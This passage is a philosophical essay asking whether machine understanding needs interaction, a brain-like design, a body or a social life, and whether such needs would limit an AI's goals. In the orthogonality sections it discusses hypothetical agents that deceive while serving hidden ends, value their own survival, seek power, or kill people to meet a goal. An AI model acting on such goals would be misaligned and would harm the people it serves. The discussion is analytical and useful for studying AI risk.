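
The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, tests this more directly in machines. Researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, which the organisers consider a human-sized amount. In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, which *BabyLM Turns 3* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described as a way to encourage models to learn from a teacher who adapts the material to the student. In one project for this track, *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a small model wrote stories and a larger one scored them. The small model then learned to write stories that would score higher.

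*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model in the interaction track did better than the models in the main track, which learned from text without a teacher. The organisers merged the two tracks because the interaction track also had too few entries to stand alone. Models that learned from pictures as well as words did no better than the organisers' baseline models.

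Learning a good deal about how language works doesn't seem to require interaction. Wilcox (2025) reports that models in the first BabyLM competition learned robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, although not yet in a way that a child plausibly could. The models could also reread the same text many times, whereas a child usually hears a remark once.

The competition doesn't show that interaction is useless. The teachers were other language models, and a score for a story gives the student much less information than a parent's puzzled question would. The standard training text also contained hateful material, and some students trained on it sometimes produced hate speech, which made it hard to sustain a conversation with a teacher. The organisers have since cleaned up the text.

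Even the models without teachers learned from people's social interactions. The latest version of the main training text includes about 28 million words of adults' speech to children, along with other conversations and film subtitles. The models were trained on records of parents helping children learn, but no parent ever responded to anything the models produced.

### Working out what other people believe

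Social skill includes working out what other people think. Psychologists often test this in children with a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who says "in the box" has reported where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is.

Language seems to help children learn to do this. *Embodied Social Cognition* (Spaulding, 2011) describes research in which deaf children whose families didn't use sign language did badly on tests of this kind until they learned to sign. The philosopher Daniel Hutto takes this as support for his view that nobody can have thoughts with definite content, such as the belief that the marble is in the basket, before mastering a public language. Spaulding rejects that view. The children might have had beliefs all along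 but had too few conversations to learn how other people's beliefs differ from their own.

Language models are exposed to plenty of language, but a right answer about Sally isn't strong evidence that a model can infer beliefs, because the story may have appeared many times in its training text. A better test would change a detail that matters. For example, the box and the basket could be made of glass, so that Sally sees where the marble is when she returns, or Anne could message her about the move while she is away. A model that follows what Sally has seen and been told should change its answer in both cases, while one that has only memorised the story will probably still answer "in the basket".

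The imitation games that language models have played also test this skill to some extent, because a player has to choose replies that give a stranger a false belief. GPT-4.5 did this well, but much of its success came from instructions to play a shy teenager, written by people who had already worked out what sort of character an interrogator would believe in.

### What current models have

Current language models learn from a great deal of social data, since people wrote much of the training text to persuade, comfort or argue with each other. The models also have considerable social skill, at least in short written conversations. It is harder to say whether they take part in social life. They can respond to an objection and revise a position during a conversation, but they seldom have a lasting place in a group whose members rely on them and remember their mistakes.

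Developers could let a model take a greater part in social life. Suppose a model worked in the same office for ten years, kept its promises and sometimes persuaded its colleagues that they were wrong. It would be hard to deny that it took part in their social life. But if engineers then copied it and switched on the copy in an empty building, the copy would know everything the original had learned from its colleagues. Someone who thinks social participation is part of understanding, and not just a way to acquire it, would have to say that the copy understood nothing until somebody spoke to it.

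## Does understanding require a brain-like architecture?

Someone could accept that the office model had ten years of real social life and still say that it understood nothing, because it isn't built like a brain. This might mean that only something with the brain's physical powers can understand. Or it might mean that a machine could be made of other materials but has to be organised to pass information around roughly as a brain does. It might also be advice to engineers that copying the brain is the quickest way to build a machine that understands. That advice could be good even if other designs would also work.

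### Does the material matter?

The brain-simulator reply to Searle's Chinese room replaces the rules for answering questions with a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron, as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If she understands the story, it is hard to see what an exact simulation of her brain would be missing.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, answers by imagining that the man in the room operates a system of water pipes, with a valve for each connection between neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, he looks up which valves to open, and the right answer comes out of the pipes. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The pipes copy the pattern in which the speaker's neurons fire, but they lack the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever allows neurons to produce thoughts about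 things.

Searle thinks that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with equivalent powers could think too. He doesn't claim that only neurons could have these powers, but he denies that running a program is enough to provide them, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

But simulating some processes also carries them out. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator circuit by circuit, and the simulated calculator adds 7 and 5, it really finds the sum. Addition only requires the right steps, whereas rain has to be wet, so the dispute is partly about which of the two understanding is more like. Searle doesn't identify the power that neurons have and pipes lack, so nobody can check whether a given machine has it.

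Functionalists think that understanding, like addition, doesn't depend on a particular kind of hardware. They define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other mental states. The philosopher Hilary Putnam supported this view in the 1960s with the example of pain. An octopus has a very different nervous system from ours, with most of its neurons in its arms. If an octopus can feel pain, pain can't simply be a particular state of a human brain. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state.

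Putnam's octopus example is a good argument against the claim that understanding needs a human brain, but a weaker one against the claim that it needs neurons, because octopuses have neurons too. A state that can exist in several materials might not be able to exist in all of them, just as people can make a knife from steel or flint but not from butter. The example doesn't show whether silicon is one of the materials that can support understanding.

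The neuron-replacement argument is meant to show that understanding does not depend on neurons. Imagine that surgeons replace a woman's neurons with tiny chips, one at a time. Each chip sends exactly the signals the old neuron would have sent, so the rest of her brain carries on as before. She still laughs at new jokes and can explain why they are funny. After some years she has no neurons left. If understanding depended on neurons, then either she lost all of it when the surgeons put in one particular chip, or it faded away while she explained jokes as well as ever. The philosopher David Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible in his version of the argument, which is about conscious experience.

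Searle later accepted that a mind might fade in this way while behaviour stayed the same. We can perhaps imagine the woman's pain disappearing while she still says "ouch". It is harder to say what she would have lost if she no longer understood jokes but could still explain them, improve them and notice when a translation had ruined them.

A more practical objection is that the chips might not be able to do everything a neuron does, such as responding to hormones and to chemicals that drift between cells. Patrick Butlin and colleagues discuss a similar view about consciousness in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited responses to research by Anthropic. On this view, current computer hardware can't reproduce some fine details of what conscious states do in animals. If the same were true of understanding, the woman's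 behaviour would change during the operation and the argument would fail. But the failure would be due to these chips being inadequate, and wouldn't show that cells have to be alive.

The argument also applies more directly to the woman than to chatbots. Her chips preserve her brain's organisation down to the individual signal, while a language model is designed very differently. Someone could agree that she still understands jokes but deny that a chatbot has ever understood them.

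The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a view called biological naturalism. Butlin and colleagues cite him among those who think that consciousness may need living cells for some reason beyond carrying out the right functions. Seth also argues that consciousness rests on a feeling of selfhood, which comes from perceiving and predicting the condition of one's own body.

This is a view about consciousness, so it extends to understanding only if understanding requires consciousness. A driver who is thinking about dinner may obey a road sign without any clear experience of reading it, which suggests that some understanding doesn't need much consciousness. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they do better than chance when asked to guess where an object there is. We would hesitate to say that they understand what is in front of them. This may be because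 they don't consciously see the object, but it may instead be because they can't describe it or make plans about it. A machine that lacked experience but could use its information freely wouldn't have the second limitation.

### Does a machine need the brain's organisation?

To compare language models with brains directly, researchers record brain activity in people reading sentences and give the same sentences to a model. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the recordings from the model's internal activity, and test it on other sentences. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that, for some recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that wasn't noise.

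This may not be evidence that the models work like brains, because a formula that combines thousands of numbers can make good predictions from any similarity between the two. For example, if long sentences produced more brain activity, and the model's activity also depended on length, the formula could make good predictions even if the brain and the model had nothing else in common. Even a match that reflects meaning may show only that both contain similar information, not that they process it in the same way. And even if every model that understood language also matched the brain, a future model might understand language without matching it, so we couldn't conclude that understanding requires the match.

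In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a similarity in organisation instead. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which has limited room and makes its contents available to the other processes. A person can then talk about the information, reason with it and use it for new purposes.

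Reporting what is in the workspace is one of the things people can do with it, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states that a model could put into words. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents its state at each position in the text as a long list of numbers, h. They calculated:

J = average of (change in h at the final layer ÷ small change in h at an earlier layer)

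J is a table with an entry for each pair of numbers, one from the earlier layer and one from the final layer. Each entry is the average ratio of the change in the final-layer number to a small change made in the earlier one. If the ratio is 3 in one text and 1 in another, the average is 2. The researchers averaged over 1,000 texts and included effects on later positions as well as the current one. Their tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, applies J to a state and converts the result into scores for words. This let them list the words that the state tended to make the model produce, immediately or later. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that such ratios are accurate only for small changes around one state, whereas the lens averages over many.

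The lens often revealed words that appeared in neither the text nor the model's answer. When the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The states that the lens picks out also had three structural features that the theory associates with a workspace:

| Feature | What Gurnee and colleagues found in the model |
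|---|---|
| Contents appear only after early processing | Meaningful words appeared from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers |
| Limited room | About 25 words were active at once, but only about six when the model read a list of unrelated words |
| Wide broadcast | The next layer amplified these states up to about ten times as much as random ones |

The researchers also changed the contents of this apparent workspace. In one experiment, described in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. The workspace apparently affected what the model could say about the language but not its automatic use of the language.

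When the researchers suppressed the strongest words in the workspace, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative. But heavy suppression reduced its score almost to zero on questions that required two steps of silent reasoning. The model did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate steps internally.

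These experiments suggest that the lens detects more than the words the model is about to produce. In another test, the workspace part of a concept accounted for 6–7% of the variation in the model's internal representation of it. Swapping this part for the same part of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping everything else.

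Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, reports in the *External commentary* that he replicated the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory, but has no strong view on whether it resembles the brain's workspace.

Butlin and colleagues also accept that the model can flexibly report and reason with some of its states. They are less sure that these states form a single system, since different states might become available through unrelated mechanisms. The evidence of wide broadcast isn't conclusive either, because the lens is designed to find states with large effects on the model's output, and such states might also have large effects inside the model. The theory also describes a workspace that connects separate specialised processes, and nobody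 has clearly identified such processes in a language model.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, list further differences. Signals in the brain travel in loops that can keep a thought going, whereas signals in an ordinary language model pass through the layers in one direction. The model can, however, use the text it has written as input. The brain's workspace probably relies on cells with unusually long connections, while the model uses the same units for workspace contents and everything else. Dehaene and Naccache think these implementation details mostly don't affect whether a machine can process information consciously.

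Dehaene and Naccache consider it more important that information should enter the workspace all at once or not at all, as it seems to in people. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the model's internal state reflected the proportions of the blend. From about where the workspace begins, it switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache find this promising but think the resemblance still needs to be demonstrated more fully.

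If understanding requires something like a global workspace, a machine may be able to develop one without its designers copying the brain. Anthropic didn't build a workspace into Claude, and the structure appeared during training. This makes it harder to dismiss language models on the grounds that their organisation is nothing like ours.

It is less clear that understanding requires a workspace. The suppression experiments suggest that this model needs one for flexible reasoning, but a different machine might reason flexibly in some other way. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution that both brains and machines reach when they have to combine information for new purposes. However, the two cases aren't fully independent, since Claude learned from text written by people whose brains already work this way. Finding a similar structure in a capable machine that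 had learned without human writing, for example by controlling a robot, would be better evidence.

None of this would persuade Searle. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the model's computations and not its hardware, so their results can't be evidence for or against theories on which consciousness depends on biological material. For the same reason, the results can't be evidence for or against theories on which understanding depends on biological material.

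### Is copying the brain the quickest route?

In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues argued that neuroscience has long driven progress in AI and could speed it up again. They proposed an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal would have to deal with the physical world as skilfully as a living one. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. They wanted researchers to focus less on language and games, which are highly developed in people, and more on abilities that evolved over hundreds of millions of years and that people share with other animals.

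The test would show whether a machine had animal-like skills but not whether it had an animal-like brain, because a robot beaver with a completely different design could pass. Passing would not always be good evidence of understanding either. Real beavers will pile sticks on a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, so they may build dams without much grasp of what dams do. An artificial beaver would give better evidence if it could also recognise when a dam was in the wrong place.

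Researchers can test whether a brain-like design helps by replacing the brain-like part of a system and leaving everything else unchanged. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore company Sapient released in June 2025. The model has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, an arrangement that Sapient based on how the brain processes information at different speeds. It has only 27 million parameters, but Sapient reported that it solved 41% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle requires working out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another.

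In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which is impressive for its size, but only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then replaced HRM's two modules with a transformer, the standard design for language models, that had about the same number of parameters. Without special tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of the original. The brain-inspired version used more computing power, which may explain part of the difference.

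Much more of the model's success came from an outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in for it to improve. Allowing one round of improvement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. ARC Prize notes that the loop resembles one in an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, though a supporter of brain-like designs could point out that brains contain loops too. ARC Prize also notes that the loop helped mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better on a single pass than one trained without the loop.

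The model's ability was also narrower than its score might suggest. It trained on worked examples from the same puzzles it would later have to solve, and it identified each puzzle by a code, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose code it hadn't seen in training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a related small model, which solved nothing when researchers replaced the correct code with a blank or random one. A person who understood a puzzle's rule wouldn't need to know its code.

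The Hierarchical Reasoning Model was disappointing, but one design doesn't show that copying the brain is a bad strategy. It borrowed a very general idea about fast and slow processing, and a closer copy might do better. However, the large language models that improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 came from research that mostly didn't try to copy the brain, so copying it doesn't look like the quickest route for written language and games on a screen. It may still be quicker for the physical skills that Zador and colleagues had in mind, which animals learn from far less experience than today's machines need.

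Engineers who copied the brain would have to decide how much of it to copy, because a brain has drives such as hunger, fear and curiosity as well as ways of processing information. The researchers Jeff Hawkins and Steven Byrnes disagree about what would happen if a machine had the brain's intelligence without its drives.

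## If understanding needed a body or a society, would that limit an agent's goals?

If engineers could copy the brain's intelligence without its hunger or fear, they could presumably give the machine some other drive instead, such as a desire for paperclips. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis think this is impossible, because a machine with no needs of its own and no place in a community wouldn't understand anything. Their argument needs three premises:

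1. The intelligence that the orthogonality thesis describes includes understanding.
2. Understanding requires a living body or a social life.
3. A living body or a social life keeps an agent's final goals within narrow limits.

If all three were true, a highly intelligent agent couldn't have just any final goal, and the possibility version of the thesis would be false. But a critic who establishes only one or two of them hasn't refuted it.

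### What kind of understanding does planning need?

Even intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense requires at least the ability to apply concepts correctly in new situations. An agent that didn't know eggs break, for example, would plan breakfast badly. If "understanding" means only this ability, then intelligence includes understanding. But then it is hard to argue that understanding requires a body, because language models without bodies can apply many concepts correctly.

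Understanding is more likely to require a body if it includes things like knowing how thirst feels. But then it is less clear that intelligence includes that kind of understanding. A general who plans to cut off a city's water has to know how long people can live without it and when they are likely to surrender, but he doesn't need to have been thirsty himself. The argument could therefore fail by using one word in two senses, which is how Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for AI risk fails.

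To avoid this, a critic would have to show that an agent without the richer kind of understanding would also plan badly. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes a view on which the limits of a biological body, including its need for energy, are part of what intelligence is. In support, it cites the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued that human concepts reflect how human bodies sense and move. Even if they are right, this suggests only that a machine with a different body, or none, would have different concepts. Such a machine might still predict the world very well.

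### Do computers fail to understand because they don't care?

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that "computers don't give a damn", a line that *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* traces to an essay he wrote in 1979. He thought that understanding ordinary language requires caring about oneself and the world. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, connects this to computers' lack of a sense of self, and so of any sense that an experience could diminish or enlarge it. For example, a reader may understand a story about a man humiliated in front of his children partly because she has a reputation of her own to lose.

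The notes also include a simpler test of understanding, the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". A reader knows that "it" is the raincoat, because a bathtub is a sensible place to leave a dripping coat.

In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland contrasts his complaint about early language programs with Searle's. Searle argued that such programs wouldn't understand anything even if they worked beautifully, while Haugeland pointed out that they didn't work and tried to explain why. Haugeland's view is therefore easier to test. Current language models can explain why someone would put a wet raincoat in a bathtub, and why a man would be ashamed to look foolish in front of his children. Either these models care about something, or a machine can explain this much without caring.

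Even if real understanding requires caring, it doesn't follow that an agent has to care about any particular thing. Some people devote their lives to collecting stamps, and a collector who loses a rare one may feel diminished by the loss. A machine could give a damn about paperclips in the same way, and a paperclip maximiser would care about them more than most people care about anything. Haugeland's remark is therefore a problem only for a machine that cares about nothing.

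He also thought that minds depend on social practices, in which people hold each other to shared standards. Taking part in these practices puts some limits on behaviour. People would soon refuse to deal with someone who never kept a promise or answered an objection. But a person could meet these standards for her own purposes. A spy can live in a foreign country for 20 years, speak its language perfectly and be a reliable colleague while working for its defeat. And someone who did absorb her community's values wouldn't necessarily be kind, because some societies have taught their members to value conquest.

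### Can anyone separate rationality from emotion and culture?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues more broadly in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that AI researchers have wrongly assumed that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites evidence that the brain's systems for thinking have many links to its systems for sensing and moving, and that people base many abstract concepts on physical ones, as when they talk about "grasping" an idea. She thinks emotions and social biases help make intelligence possible, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a "pure rationality" without them.

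Mitchell criticises Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent climate control system decides to restore the old level of carbon dioxide by getting rid of people. She thinks such examples assume an unlikely machine, one that is superintelligent and has a computer's speed and precision but lacks humanlike common sense. However, the climate system might have plenty of common sense and still get rid of people, because, as Bensinger argued against Loosemore, a machine can know that nobody wanted a result and not care.

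Her evidence also comes from human beings, in whom thinking and feeling evolved together. Someone who had studied only horses would have found no evidence that anything could pull a cart without an appetite for hay. People later built engines that could pull carts without any appetite, though they need fuel, as a computer needs electricity.

In *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, an interview about the philosophy of mind, Wolfendale (2021) warns against treating a fact about human minds as a fact about every possible mind, and against assuming that whatever makes an ability possible must also limit it. His example is a theorem that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing it. Nobody could do this to a real ball, and when the theorem was first proved, nobody could picture how it would work. Several mathematicians eventually found a way to picture it, including Bernard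 Morin, who was blind. Their sense of space may have begun with reaching and turning, but they could use it to think about something that no body can do.

Caring could be similar. Animals may have first come to want things because of hunger and pain, but people now also want to prove theorems and save old churches.

Mitchell is more cautious in her conclusion, where one of her open questions is how far anyone can separate emotions, objectives and bodies from the rest of human cognition. If separating them is very difficult, engineers may find it much easier to build intelligent machines with humanlike goals than with others. That would count against the no-extra-difficulty and practical versions of the orthogonality thesis. The separation would have to be impossible in every design to threaten the possibility version, and evidence about humans can't easily show that.

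### Does meaning begin with staying alive?

Enactivists hold that a mind is inseparable from the body and its surroundings, and that an organism thinks by acting in the world. Many of them add that meaning begins with an organism's need to keep itself alive. A bacterium, for example, swims towards sugar and away from poison. On this view, those molecules are good or bad only for something that could die.

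Heylighen gives a similar account of where values come from. He thinks even a cell's membrane has a primitive system of values, since it lets food in and keeps toxins out. A data centre also needs energy, but if the power failed, the AI running there would do nothing to restore it.

This is a plausible account of how values began, but it doesn't establish what every mind must value now. Heylighen says that people can consciously choose goals that go beyond their present situation. Some of these goals conflict with survival. Hunger strikers know better than most of us what food means to a living body, and they refuse it for a cause. If people with living bodies can have such goals, it is hard to see why having a living body would prevent a machine from wanting paperclips.

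A paperclip maximiser would usually try to survive, because it could then make more paperclips. An enactivist might insist that it must also value survival for its own sake. It could then have two final goals, to survive and to make paperclips. This would be an exception to the orthogonality thesis, since no intelligent agent could want only paperclips, but people who worry about such machines would be no less worried.

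### A network with something at stake

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested whether having needs could help a machine to learn. They trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits. A network's learning rate determines how much it changes after each example, and engineers often fix this in advance. In this experiment, the digits could change it:

1. The network looks at an image and guesses which digit it shows.
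2. After every 100 images, it has a chance to change its learning rate. If its latest guess is 5 or more, it can raise the rate by a small step. If the guess is 4 or less, it can lower the rate.
3. It simulates itself learning from the last 100 images, once with the change and once without.
4. It makes the change only if the changed version classifies those images more accurately.

Man and colleagues compare this to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and also needs an occasional drink to stay at the right level of alertness. To make the network's world less predictable, they repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that a picture of a zero might count as a nine. They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed fixed and another whose rate drifted at random.

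When the labels stayed the same, the network with the fixed learning rate was the most accurate, and the self-regulating network was slightly worse. With 500 label swaps in each pass through the data, or about one every 100 images, the fixed network did little better than chance, while the self-regulating one kept improving. The results were similar for pictures of clothes. When calm and turbulent periods alternated, the self-regulating network quickly raised its learning rate in the turbulent periods but tended not to lower it afterwards, which may have made it less accurate in the calm ones.

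Man and colleagues think the results illustrate the advantage of having "skin in the game". But the need may not explain the advantage. A network that can learn faster does better when the labels keep changing. An ordinary program could try a higher and a lower learning rate after every 100 images and keep whichever worked better, without any digit affecting it. Man and colleagues didn't test such a program, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate.

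The network was also less vulnerable than it sounds, because in the published outline of the program, the effect depends on the digit the network guesses, not the one it is shown. If it mistakes a 3 for an 8, it gets the effect of an 8, which matches its prediction.

Even if the need did help, it didn't determine what the network was for. The same design worked with digits and clothes, and the researchers decided which answers were right. They could presumably have used it to sort straight paperclips from bent ones. Man and colleagues also ask what could go wrong with robots that try to preserve themselves. They mention an earlier proposal to give such machines more feelings, so that the machines could empathize with others. If needing to maintain themselves made machines care about others, nobody would have to add empathy separately.

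### Would a machine that understood suffering want to stop it?

David Pearce thinks that a mind that fully understood suffering would be moved by it. When someone has her hand on a hot stove, knowing that the pain is bad already includes wanting it to stop. Pearce holds that other people's pain is just as bad as our own, and that we can ignore it only because we don't feel it. On his view, a superintelligence with complete knowledge of other minds would know their pain as directly as its own, so it couldn't turn them into paperclips with indifference.

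Unlike the enactivists, Pearce gives a reason to think that understanding would rule out cruel goals in particular. But someone who feels a victim's pain wants the feeling to stop, and helping the victim is only one way to stop it. A machine that felt everyone's pain might disconnect itself from them, or kill them painlessly.

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, also say that they feel pain but don't seem to mind it. Pearce could answer that these people aren't suffering, so they don't show that anyone could understand suffering and be indifferent to it. But if fully understanding suffering includes being moved by it, a paperclip maximiser wouldn't fully understand it. It could still learn by observation when people scream, run away or give in. Pearce may be right about complete knowledge, but an agent could lack that knowledge and still be extremely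 good at planning.

### Does every body favour some goals?

Bennett's argument starts from AIXI and doesn't depend on feelings. AIXI gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe. The program's length depends on the universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Bennett regards this machine as a kind of body because it interprets AIXI's software and so determines what AIXI does. Similarly, a reader's language determines whether "Gift" on a label means a present, as in English, or poison, as in German.

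If AIXI only had to predict a sequence of numbers, the choice of machine would matter little, because it could change the number of mistakes only by a limited amount. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that the choice can matter enormously when AIXI has to act. The proof uses a machine that makes AIXI almost certain it will never get another reward if it departs from some policy, such as sitting still. On a scale where the greatest possible value is 1:

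belief in the threat = 1 / (1 + ε)

value of disobeying ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

Here ε is any small positive number. If ε is 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that the threat is real, and it expects disobedience to be worth at most 0.0099. It will therefore sit still as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Since it never disobeys, it never discovers that the threat is empty.

This supports Bennett's claim that AIXI's performance depends on what interprets it. But the machine has changed AIXI's beliefs, not its goal, which is still to maximize reward. AIXI does nothing because its beliefs about how to get reward are wrong.

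Bennett argues that every body favours some goals over others. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) gives the formal background. A body provides a "vocabulary", roughly the set of facts that can be true or false of the system. An agent learns a task from examples of correct behaviour, and the fewer examples it needs, the more intelligent it is. With some vocabularies, an agent can learn a given task from fewer examples.

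For instance, imagine one robot with a magnetic sensor and no camera, and another with a camera and no magnetic sensor. The first can quickly learn to separate steel buttons from plastic ones that look the same, and the second can quickly learn to separate red buttons from blue ones. Neither could learn the other's task, however good its software was.

Each robot's body suits a different task, but that doesn't mean either robot wants to do what it is good at. In Bennett's formal account, behaviour is goal-directed if some outputs count as correct, and he says it is arbitrary which ones do. A very short man might want to play professional basketball more than anything else, even though his body makes that difficult. The orthogonality thesis is about what agents want, so showing that a body makes some goals harder to achieve isn't enough to refute it.

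The possibility version also allows each agent to have a different body, suited to its own goal. Someone who wanted to sort steel buttons, for example, could build the robot with the magnetic sensor. In one of his theorems, Bennett similarly starts with a task and picks the vocabulary and policy that would be most intelligent for it. His argument works better against a claim Armstrong had already declined to make, that an agent could keep the same body, switch to any other goal and be just as intelligent.

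Bennett could reply that choosing a body for each goal only produces specialists, and that a robot that sorts buttons isn't highly intelligent. This is a fair point, since a dangerous paperclip maximiser would have to be good at many things, including mining and negotiation. But some bodies suit a huge range of goals. People use the same hands for surgery and for playing the piano, and someone who can't sense magnetism can buy a magnet. Wolfendale points out that skilled people treat tools as temporary parts of their bodies. An experienced pool player feels the impact at the tip of the cue, not in her hands. The more versatile a body is, the less it should favour any particular goal.

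It is also unclear what counts as a body in this argument. Ma and Narayanan are right that the same program can run on different hardware, but something still has to interpret the program, as Bennett argues. If whatever interprets it counts as a body, then every working computer has one, and Bennett's argument doesn't support the view that understanding needs a living body, one that gets hungry and can die.

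This argument may still have some force against the practical version of the thesis. If companies run most AI systems on similar hardware and connect them to the same kinds of data and tools, those systems will be better at some tasks than others, and companies will probably give them goals that suit those strengths.

### Intelligence without human drives

Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who studies the brain, thinks that the neocortex, the human brain's folded outer layer, learns a model of the world, while older parts supply drives such as hunger and fear. He thinks a machine that copied only the neocortex would have knowledge but no desires of its own, so he doesn't expect it to try to take over the world unless people give it a motive.

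The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also separates learning from drives, though somewhat differently from Hawkins. He thinks engineers would have to give a brain-like machine some drives to make it useful. It would probably need something like curiosity to become intelligent, but it wouldn't need the social instincts that lead most people to care about each other. He is much more worried than Hawkins because engineers could build an intelligent machine without those instincts.

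If the two men are right about the brain, even a machine that closely resembled one could have very different goals from ours. Nobody has built such a machine, so this is still a hypothesis. Learning and drives also affect each other in real brains. For example, a hungry animal notices and remembers where food is. But a different drive could affect learning in a similar way, and a paperclip maximiser might be just as good at remembering where to find steel.

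Some people also seem to understand others without caring about them. People with strong psychopathic traits have human bodies and brains, and most grew up among other people. Many can work out what others believe and want well enough to charm and defraud them, but have little concern for what happens to them. A living body, a social life and a human brain therefore don't guarantee kindness, even in someone who understands people fairly well.

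People with these traits are good evidence that understanding can exist without compassion. However, they often seem to be worse than others at recognising fear in a face, so some of their lack of concern may be linked to a lack of understanding. They are weak evidence that a creature like us could care only about paperclips, because they tend to want familiar things, such as money, status and excitement.

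A need to survive might even make a machine more dangerous. Heylighen argues that natural selection makes organisms selfish because they have to compete for resources. He traces pecking orders, wars and coups to this competition, and he thinks today's AI systems have no similar desire for power because they didn't evolve that way. But if he is right, a machine that had to compete to stay alive would be more likely to develop such a desire. So even if real intelligence needs a vulnerable body, that isn't much reason to feel safe.

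### Which answers would threaten the thesis?

A requirement for a body or a social life would matter less if it applied only while a machine was learning. Engineers could copy what the machine had learned into another one and try to give the copy a new goal. The possibility version would survive if they could succeed at all, but the no-extra-difficulty version would be in trouble if the change was unusually hard to make. The table shows how each set of answers would affect the three versions, leaving aside other arguments against them:

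| If this is true | Possibility version | No-extra-difficulty version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning doesn't need the kind of understanding that requires a body or a social life | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| A body or a social life is only the cheapest route to understanding, but it favours some goals | Unaffected | Threatened, if other goals cost extra | Threatened |
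| An agent needs one to acquire understanding, but its goals can change afterwards | Unaffected | Threatened, if changing them is unusually hard | Threatened, if developers seldom change them |
| An agent always needs one, but can still have almost any goal | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| An agent always needs one, and must value its own survival for its own sake | True with an exception | True with an exception | Weakened, because intelligence would predict one goal |
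| An agent always needs one, and this rules out most final goals | False | False | Probably false |
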